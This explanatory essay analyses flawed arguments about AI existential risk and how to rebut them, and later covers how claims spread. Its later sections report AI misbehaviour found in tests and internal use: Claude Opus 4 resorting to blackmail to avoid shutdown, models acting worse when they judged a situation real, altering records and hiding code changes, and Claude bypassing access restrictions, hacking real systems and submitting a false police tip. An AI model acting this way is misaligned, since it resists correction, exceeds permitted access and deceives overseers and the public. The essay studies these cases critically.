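# How Flawed Arguments About AI Safety Spread and What Makes Rebuttals Effective

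## What makes an argument flawed, and what a rebuttal can attack

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. People argue about it in academic papers, interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and many of their arguments dismiss or exaggerate the risks on weak grounds. Critics have carefully answered many of these arguments, but an answer only helps the people who read it, and even they don't always change their minds.

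After someone makes a claim about AI, other people share it and a critic answers it. Some people who saw the claim see the answer next to it, while others see it much later or never. Each of them eventually believes the claim or drops it, but people can go on using information in their reasoning even after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Judging the argument behind the claim means checking its facts and inferences, regardless of whether its conclusion is comforting or frightening.

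### What AI safety researchers worry about

The most serious worry about AI is existential risk, the possibility that it causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main routes to extinction. The first is accidents and misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a deadly pathogen. In the second, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests, and people lose the ability to stop it.

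The loss-of-control route relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give a system reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces this idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who expected any efficient goal-directed system to make itself more efficient, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For example, a system that plans train timetables and one that designs drugs have very different goals, but neither can continue its work after being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the reasoning and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could have a trivial or harmful goal. The claim is that a capable system with a goal may have a reason to protect itself, not that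 every AI system will.

### The parts of an argument

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, responded to the scenario of AI wiping out humanity by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues quote him as one example of the popular argument that we can always switch AI off, so there is no danger. Schmidt seems to have changed his view since then. In 2023 he called AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

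That sentence is an argument in the logician's sense. It has a premise, a statement offered as a reason ("we can always switch it off"), and a conclusion ("there is no danger"). The word "so" marks the inference, the step from premises to conclusion. It also has at least one implicit premise, which the argument needs but its author never states. The field that studies everyday reasoning, informal logic, has a routine for bringing such things into the open. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes it, one discards digressions, turns rhetorical questions like Schmidt's into plain statements, and writes down what the author left unsaid. Here the result might be:

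- **Premise:** People can always switch an AI system off.
- **Implicit premise:** They will notice the danger and act on it before the harm is irreversible.
- **Conclusion:** AI poses no existential danger.

This reconstruction changes the conclusion slightly, because "no danger" is absurd if taken literally. Plenty of machines with off switches hurt people. Logicians follow a principle of charity, which means choosing the reading that makes an argument most credible when several are possible. For implicit premises, this often means choosing the weakest assumption that would still connect the stated premise to the conclusion. A less charitable critic could attribute to Schmidt the belief that people foresee every harm from every machine and easily refute it, but that would leave his actual argument unanswered.

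If the premises of a deductively valid argument are true, its conclusion must be true. A valid argument with true premises is called sound. Outside mathematics, people usually rely on weaker arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes deduction from arguments whose premises only make the conclusion more likely, such as a forecast from past cases. Arguments for predictions about AI are nearly always of this weaker kind, so falling short of proof is not a flaw in them. Many informal logicians evaluate an argument by asking whether its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it.

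### Attacking the premise, the inference or the relevance

A rebuttal is a reply that gives reasons why an argument fails. The most direct kind denies a premise. For example, Swoboda and colleagues challenge the premise that people can always switch off a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human performance in nearly every domain. Before anyone tried to shut it down, it could store copies of itself in many places, or work its way so deeply into power grids and financial networks that a shutdown would disrupt society. The premise fails if either possibility is plausible.

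The word "always" makes that premise fragile, and one credible exception is enough to break it. Showing that AI systems are *likely* to resist shutdown takes far more, and here the critics' own reasoning needs the same inspection. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the usual case in steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an AI agent improves its chances of reaching its goal by preserving itself.
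2. So agents with such goals are likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad, a philosopher, finds two gaps. First, an agent may have many goals, and self-preservation could help some of them while conflicting with others, such as respect for human preferences. Second, the argument is about shutdown in general, but the case that matters is shutdown when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with those goals has a reason to stop. Assuming that the agent cares little about human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh the catastrophe, would close both gaps, but these are strong assumptions that don't follow from step 1.

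A critic can also grant every stated premise and attack the inference. Even if every AI system had an off switch that worked perfectly, it wouldn't follow that there is no existential danger. If a group is using an AI system to design a weapon, the people who control the switch are the ones doing the harm. In other cases, the damage may be done before anyone thinks of pressing it.

A critic can often describe the same fault as either a missing premise or a bad inference. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the thought of an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one." This is good advice, but as a reason not to worry it depends on two assumptions that Swoboda and colleagues spell out: that people can recognize when they are about to build something dangerous, and that everyone able to build it will cooperate in holding back. They doubt both. On cooperation, they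 cite a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development, which no leading lab joined. That is some evidence of how companies behave under competition, but one ignored letter is weak evidence of what governments would do if the danger were plain.

Finally, a rebuttal can attack an argument's relevance. An argument can have true premises and a good inference and still prove something that nobody had disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of someone who answers the claim that Calgary is the fastest-growing city in Canada by proving that it isn't the biggest. The off-switch argument often has this flaw. A company can certainly turn off the servers that run today's chatbot, but that settles very little if the question was about much more capable systems that nobody has built yet. People who argue that AI is dangerous can make the same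 mistake. Someone who is asked for reasons to expect human extinction and answers with a list of chatbots giving bad medical advice has shown that AI causes harm, but not that we should expect extinction.

A straw man is a kind of irrelevant argument in which the critic distorts an opponent's view to make it easier to refute. For example, a researcher says that some future AI systems may have reason to resist shutdown, and a critic replies that computers don't fear death. The researcher never claimed that they do, and the argument from instrumental convergence requires only that a system have a goal that shutdown would interrupt.

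### A refuted argument can have a true conclusion

Refuting the off-switch argument doesn't show that AI is dangerous. AI might be safe for a different reason, perhaps because the systems people build turn out to care about human preferences. Likewise, the gaps in the case for shutdown resistance leave that case incomplete, but they don't show that AI systems will let people switch them off.

The Fallacy Files, a reference website about faulty reasoning, uses the name *Bad Reasons Fallacy* for the mistake of rejecting a conclusion because an argument for it is bad. As the page explains, an argument with a false premise fails to prove its conclusion, but this does not make the conclusion false. For example, if a forecast of rain came from a broken instrument, it may rain anyway.

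The Fallacy Files' *Fallacy Fallacy* makes an exception when all the common arguments for a claim are fallacious and its proponents bear the burden of proof. It is then reasonable to reject the claim, at least provisionally. With AI, people disagree about who bears that burden. A sceptic will say that extinction is an extraordinary prediction and that those who make it owe the evidence, while a worried researcher will say that anyone building a potentially uncontrollable machine owes evidence that it is safe. The sceptic may be answering a question about what to believe, and the researcher a question about what to permit.

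### Errors, and disagreements that are not errors

People who call an argument "confused" can mean quite different things by it, and the right reply depends on which.

Some arguments rest on a false factual claim, which a rebuttal can refute by checking the record. "No serious AI researcher worries about extinction" is false, because leading researchers have signed public statements saying that they do. "All the experts agree that AI will kill us" is also false.

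An invalid inference is harder to spot, because every fact in the argument may be correct. "Experts disagree about the risk, so the risk is small" starts from a true premise, but disagreement is equally compatible with a large risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines an inference on the other side of the debate, from "power is useful for many goals" to "AI systems will seek power." He notes that money is useful for many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe also requires AI systems to seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is much more than seeking some power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for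 a wide range of goals, but thinks it may be little help in predicting what an agent will do unless one knows something about its final goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Equivocation is an error of a different kind: a word changes its meaning partway through an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a textbook case. Death is the end of life, and so is happiness, from which it supposedly follows that the two are the same. "End" means "finish" when it is said of death and "purpose" when it is said of happiness. Arguments about AI are full of words that invite this. Take "goal":

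- A chess program has a goal.
- Anything with a goal has a reason to stay switched on.
- So a chess program has a reason to stay switched on.

In the first line, "goal" means the result that the designers built the program to produce. In the second, it must mean an outcome that a system plans towards while taking account of its own situation, including whether it will still be running. An ordinary chess program has a goal only in the first sense, since it chooses moves but has no representation of its power supply. People who dismiss the risk use "intelligence" just as ambiguously when they say that a superintelligent machine would be too intelligent to do something as stupid as destroying humanity. That doesn't follow if intelligence means skill at reaching any goal. It is more plausible if intelligence includes wisdom or moral sense, but then they have to show that the machines people build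 will have those qualities.

Technical terms can also change meaning within an argument. Thorstad observes that on common definitions, a system is "misaligned" if it has any goal that is undesirable from a human point of view. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would qualify. It is easy to believe that companies will build misaligned systems in this sense, and that a misaligned system might disempower humanity if "misaligned" instead means that it places far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment. But these two claims don't show that companies will build systems that might disempower humanity unless someone also shows that they will build the second kind. "Existential" is used inconsistently too. Swoboda and colleagues found some researchers who warn of the risk treating "existential" and "catastrophic" as synonyms, and one critic of the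 warnings using "existential threats" and "long-term risks" interchangeably.

People can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) reviews the scientific evidence, with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to a law firm's summary of the report, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, loss of control may happen if systems become able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. Experts' views on how likely that is vary widely. Two people can know the same facts, use their words consistently and reason well, and still give very different odds that AI companies will cooperate in time or that training will produce systems that care what people want. No record exists that would settle these questions, and calling one of them confused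 does not refute their view.

That protection covers the forecast but not everything a forecaster says in its defence. A reasonable person can hold the opinion "I expect we will be able to switch these systems off", but "We know we can always switch them off" is a claim about present knowledge, so a critic can ask for the evidence.

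## Common flawed arguments about AI safety, for and against worry

The off-switch argument is usually part of a longer argument that humanity will get many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Blake Richards and three co-authors made this case in *Noema* magazine in 2023. They wrote that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, computer chips and data centres, so it would have as much reason to preserve us as we have to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. They argued that it could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and that people could change course long before then.

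Swoboda and colleagues combine this with the off switch and with Pinker's advice not to build a doomsday computer, and call the result the Checkpoints for Intervention argument:

1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints, such as building it, giving up control of its resources, automating the whole economy and letting it near weapons of mass destruction.
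2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe.

The second step is the weak one. It depends on the same two assumptions as Pinker's advice, that people will recognize the danger and cooperate. The danger may be hard to recognize, because AI models have gained abilities their developers did not predict, and tools for looking inside a model can give plausible but misleading explanations. Swoboda and colleagues are even more doubtful about the later checkpoints. They expect a superintelligence to make its own money on financial markets, win people over with persuasive content, and hack into any weapons facility it had not been given access to.

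That reply also has a weakness, which is that the system people face at a checkpoint may not be superintelligent yet. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at persuasion and planning, which makes it easy to conclude that nobody could stop it. But if AI abilities grow gradually or unevenly, some checkpoints will come while people can still do something.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. Most worried researchers agree that people *can* prevent a catastrophe, and many of them work on safety for that reason. But being reassured requires knowing that people *will* prevent it, and the argument gives no reason to think so. The argument is still a good reason to decide in advance which steps to forbid and how to recognize them.

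### Blaming people instead of machines

Another popular argument is that the real danger is human stupidity and malice. People believe the hype about AI, give it careless instructions, use it for crimes and fail to regulate it, and none of this requires a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. In condensed form:

1. AI can only cause an existential catastrophe with the help of human failings.
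2. So we can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. We have other good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Someone can accept the first three lines and still reject the fourth. Pilot error contributes to many plane crashes, but airlines can't train pilots to avoid it without knowing how planes stall and what happens when an engine fails. Similarly, researchers may need to study the fatal scenarios to find out which human mistakes with AI would be fatal.

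The first line is also doubtful. Several research teams could each work carefully and publish results that are dangerous only in combination. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too, but if every possible cause counts as one, the first line is true of all technology and doesn't help us decide what to do. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may not be able to overcome their failings well enough. They point to the wide disagreement between two leading researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, who warns of catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who dismisses the idea. At least one camp of experts must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt a plan that relies on human judgement.

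A more modest version of the argument is still sound. Better regulation, training and design would prevent many serious harms from AI, whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public debates such risks, uses this editorial as its example of critics who want to push the issue aside. The complaint is common, and Swoboda and colleagues break it into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. The second is that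 anything with these effects distracts from the harm AI is doing now.

The argument's main problem is its causal claims. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, while people were talking about extinction, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is the opposite of what the argument predicts, though one governor's choices can't settle the matter.

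People also often use the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction to answer whether extinction is likely, which is a separate question. Extinction might still be likely even if talk of it did distract everyone.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether talk of existential risk from AI lowers people's concern about its present harms. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a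 control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of *immediate* harms, where a negative number would suggest that they distracted people from those harms. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

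| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
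| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects suggests distraction. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The one clear result came from the first study, where headlines about existential risk made people *more* inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harm. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

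This is good evidence against a large effect on public opinion, but it can't rule out a small one, and the paper's title is firmer than its results. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the LessWrong forum, went further, reporting that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi wrote that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. They also measured what people think after reading five headlines, while the *Nature* editors were worried about governments and companies. Erich Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI* (2023) bears more directly on the editors' worry. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he found that search interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that AI ethics organizations were still getting funding.

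The sounder argument is about particular trade-offs. A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation that spends a grant on one problem can't spend it on another. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be *some* distraction of this kind. Someone who thinks a particular committee has its priorities wrong can say so without claiming that one whole topic crowds out another.

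### "People worried before, and nothing happened"

Many people dismiss AI risk by naming an earlier scare that came to nothing, such as overpopulation or global cooling. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander dissects a version in which people reason that AI will be safe because coffee was once thought dangerous and turned out to be safe. Nothing in this argument connects coffee to AI. People also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which killed or poisoned many of them.

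Alexander looks for a better argument the speaker might have in mind. Perhaps it is that most technologies turn out fine, but overpopulation and global cooling aren't technologies. Perhaps it is that prophecies of doom always fail, but nobody prophesied that coffee would end the world, and some predictions of mass death have come true. Or perhaps the coffee story is meant to remind people of many false alarms. In that case the speaker has to show that false alarms are more common than dangers people ignored, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or could.

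How the speaker chose the example also matters. A past scare picked at random would be weak evidence about scares in general, but one picked because it came to nothing is hardly evidence at all, since everyone already knew that at least one scare had come to nothing.

Alexander then finds the same flaw on his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a useful warning to people who say superintelligence is impossible. But it has the same form as the coffee argument: experts were wrong about one impossibility, so they may be wrong about this one. It refutes only people who claim to be 100% certain, and few do. Experts have also been right to call plenty of things impossible,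 such as perpetual motion machines.

Even the coffee story is wrong. Rulers feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and according to Alexander, the people who organized in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

A sounder argument would use a base rate, meaning how often warnings of a given kind have come true. Someone would have to collect past warnings without looking at how they turned out, count how many came true, and explain why AI warnings belong among them. For human extinction, the record can contain only false alarms, because nobody would be left to write down a correct warning. Still, the many past false alarms are a fair reason to ask for specific evidence before believing a new one.

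### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

A more serious objection is that no evidence could ever count against the people who predict extinction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge at length. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's thesis is that AI systems trained with methods like today's will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once they are powerful enough they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. The core of the objection is:

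1. A theory earns belief by making predictions that could turn out wrong.
2. The book's theory fits whatever today's AI systems do. Bad behaviour confirms that they have alien drives, and good behaviour only reflects training to seem nice.
3. So we have no evidence for the theory, and it is implausible.

Barnett and colleagues compare it to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office. The cookies are compatible with a plot, but nobody should believe in one without specific evidence.

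The second line has some force. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour by AI models, including cheating on coding tasks and flattering users, and write that these "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts". Yet they also say that a model's friendliness is not much evidence about its real motives. Under probability theory, good behaviour can be weaker evidence than bad behaviour, but if bad behaviour counts for their theory, good behaviour must count at least slightly against it. Suppose their theory gives a 20% chance of catching some kind of misbehaviour in a given year, and a rival theory gives a 5% chance. Catching it would multiply the odds in favour of their theory by four. A year without catching it would lower the odds to about 84% of what they were (80 divided by 95), and four such years in a row would cut them by about half.

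To support a theory, a prediction also has to be one that rival theories don't make. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay argues that Yudkowsky shouldn't get credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit flaws in their instructions, because researchers had seen this happen long before. In a 1998 experiment, two researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

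The last line of the objection does not follow, because a claim that nobody can test yet may still be true. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a reply by someone who is optimistic about AI safety, accepts that the arguments for extinction are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but denies that this makes them wrong. The cookie comparison is misleading because we trust the coworker based on how much we know about coworkers and how rarely they poison anyone. We have no comparable record for machines much more capable than people.

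Barnett and colleagues think today's systems are informative because millions of people use them every day, and we rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no current model could take over or survive without people, so a plot would gain it nothing. If that is right, we would expect to see no plots today whether or not much stronger models would be dangerous, so the absence of plots doesn't show which view is correct. Barnett and colleagues also expect developers to make powerful AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions and fixing the problems that appear. They support this with the growing obedience of OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5. But all of those models were too weak to take over, so their record doesn't test the claim about much stronger ones either.

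The two sides come closest to a productive disagreement over the period before AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think that safety methods must work on the first try, because failure with an AI that powerful would leave no chance to try again. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, they argue, is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but can't take over the world, and AI systems will pass through a similar stage in which people can observe and correct problems. This is a better form of the Checkpoints argument, since it doesn't require anyone to outwit a superintelligence, but it does require that faults be visible at that middle stage. S.K. thinks they may not be, because the most advanced models can probably tell when someone is testing them. People can already investigate whether this is so.

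Elsewhere in the exchange, both sides make arguments that don't address the point in dispute. Barnett and colleagues argue that the six kinds of misbehaviour are human and not alien, since Hitler, for example, was a real person and an antisemite. S.K. disagrees, citing a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals. But a forum commenter points out that it hardly matters whether the behaviour is called human or alien, because a single human with overwhelming power and selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Another commenter fairly replies that alien preferences are central to this book's argument, even if other arguments for extinction don't need them. When Yudkowsky and Soares are accused of reinterpreting their theory whenever new evidence arrives, S.K. answers that there is no known goal one could safely give an AI. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether they keep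 reinterpreting their theory.

The analogy with evolution is harder to judge. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, yet humans came to love ice cream, so training will give AI systems equally unexpected preferences. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only select genes, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every connection in the network directly. A commenter objects that developers don't choose each adjustment. They choose a fairly simple measure of success, and a standard rule calculates the adjustments, so being able to change every connection doesn't necessarily let developers control which goals the system develops. Evolution and gradient descent do differ in the way Barnett and colleagues describe, but how much control this gives developers is an open question.

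Critics should describe the prediction correctly before they call it untestable. El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that both *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, assert that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But the book predicts what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, and humanity survives in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*.

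Only one part of the objection is valid. People who are very confident of extinction should say in advance what they expect to see from the next few generations of AI, and what would make them less confident.

### Half of AI researchers and the 10% chance

People who warn about AI also use flawed arguments. In *The AI Dilemma*, a widely watched 2023 talk, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because we can't control AI. Others shortened this to "experts say there is a 10% chance that AI will kill us all".

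The number comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 738 (roughly 17%) responded. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so the claim is based on answers from about 160 people. They estimated how likely it was that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10%, so half of those who answered did say 10% or more.

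The popular version turns about 160 respondents into "AI researchers". Pollsters often generalize from small samples, but with a 17% response rate we can't be sure that the people who replied think like those who didn't. The popular version also shortens "extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power" to "extinction", although the original phrase would also cover a world in which people survive under the control of machines. The wording of the question made a large difference too. When AI Impacts asked about AI causing the same outcomes for *any* reason, the median fell to 5%. Logically, it should not have fallen, because losing control of AI is only one of the possible reasons. The drop suggests that many of these answers are rough impressions rather than calculations.

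A much larger survey followed a year later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), with responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The original claim of "half" is therefore at the top of the range, but not far off. Different numbers also circulate because people cite different surveys. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, open their paper with a median of 5%, which they call a frequently cited fact, citing a 2018 survey article.

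Even an accurate figure wouldn't show that the chance of extinction *is* 10%. Building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on civilization, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events. Surveys that ask experts which premises they accept are more informative than a single probability. But a large minority of published AI researchers, and perhaps half, think the chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction is at least one in ten, which is enough to refute the claim that only outsiders worry about it.

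### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI models would act against an employer. As The Decoder reported, it placed 16 leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Meta, in simulated companies as email agents that had access to sensitive data and could send messages without human oversight. In one scenario, the model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, though the researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid the shutdown.

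Retellings often omit all of this, leaving only the claim that an AI blackmailed someone to save itself. For example, the Gulf News headline *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* doesn't mention that Claude had threatened a fictional character. The blackmail did at least occur in a test, whereas the simulation in the 2023 story of a rogue military drone that killed its operator was never run. Yudkowsky and Soares also include "Claude Opus 4 blackmailing" in their list of misbehaviour. The version that Barnett and colleagues quote doesn't mention a test, but they shortened the entry and may have cut the mention. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) did better with a later study, in which Claude kept raising a safety concern after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive had dismissed it, and coached an employee in whistleblowing.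 Its report calls the chief executive fictional and includes Anthropic's statement that these weren't real incidents.

It is a mistake to conclude that models generally do something because one model did it in a scenario built to tempt it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported that the company had seen no such behaviour in real use, but it advised caution about giving models sensitive information and little supervision. This narrower conclusion is sounder, and one well-documented case is enough to support it. If a model's training doesn't stop it from blackmailing someone in a simulation, a company shouldn't assume that the same training will stop it in a real office.

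Anthropic's results don't fit well with the opposite claim, made by some people, that a test proves nothing because the model was only playing along. The researchers told Claude to work out whether it was in a test, and it misbehaved *more* when it concluded that the situation was real. This is only a correlation, since Claude reached those conclusions itself, but it raises the possibility that tests make models look better than they are. Anthropic later had the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage of the model's safety documentation that Willison quotes, the company declined to report full results from a set of extreme scenarios because the model kept mentioning that it was being tested. So a report of a good result in a simulation should also describe the conditions.

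The claim that "Claude blackmails people" is also out of date. According to Gulf News, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said it had completely removed the behaviour from newer models. Anthropic's own follow-up makes a weaker claim of substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. It also describes new failures in other simulations, where models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human to act for them.

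### "Models only misbehave in contrived tests"

Sceptics used the missing conditions to argue that if every alarming story came from an artificial scenario, then models misbehave only in such scenarios and ordinary users have nothing to fear. In 2025 the premise seemed reasonable, since Anthropic had reported no real cases of the kind it was testing for. But the inference was weak even then, because companies were only beginning to let AI models act on their own, so there had been few chances for anything to go wrong.

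In 2026 the premise became false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A sceptic can fairly say that the models were following instructions in what they had reason to think was an exercise. Reporting that "Claude hacked real organizations" without this context repeats the mistake of the blackmail headlines.

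A second report, published that October, is harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of behaviour on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In one case from July, reported for the Associated Press in Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude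 AI submits a false tip* (2026) quoted the police's response that "cases involve real victims, grieving families". Unlike the blackmail scenario, the task put no pressure on the model and gave it no reason to deceive anyone.

A sceptic can still argue that the most alarming behaviour, such as blackmail, has so far appeared only in simulations, though these reports contradict the broader claim that models only misbehave in contrived tests. None of the actions in Anthropic's October report was blackmail, and Anthropic found that they had minimal impact and considered them much less severe than the break-ins. They happened during evaluations and the company's internal use, so we can't infer from them how often Claude does such things for ordinary customers. Anyone who made the broader claim in 2025 did so before the October report existed, so a critic who quotes them should give the date.

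## Why confident, simple claims are shared more

"An AI blackmailed someone to save itself" fits in a headline, while the accurate version needs a paragraph to explain the simulated company, the fictional manager and the options the researchers had taken away. Each version's reach depends on who publishes it first and how many readers pass it on. A small difference in how readily people share a claim can make a large difference to its total audience.

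### How sharing multiplies an audience

Mathematicians model sharing as a branching process, a tool they first developed to study how family surnames die out. Suppose each reader of a claim brings in R new readers on average. If A people read it first, they bring in A × R more, who bring in A × R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total readership is:

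A + AR + AR² + AR³ + … = A / (1 − R)

The table works this out for a claim with 1,000 first readers. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements.

| R | Second round | Third round | Total readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 810 | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 950 | about 900 | 20,000 |

So R = 0.9 multiplies the first audience by 10, while R = 0.5 only doubles it. Small changes matter most when R is close to 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the readership, while going from 0.5 to 0.55 adds only about 11%. If R is 1 or more, the formula doesn't apply, and the claim can keep spreading until there are no new people to reach.

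R is the chance that a reader shares the claim, multiplied by the number of new people each share reaches. If one reader in 100 shares it and each share reaches 50 new people, R is 0.5. A writer has little control over how many followers readers have, but can do a lot to make readers want to share the claim.

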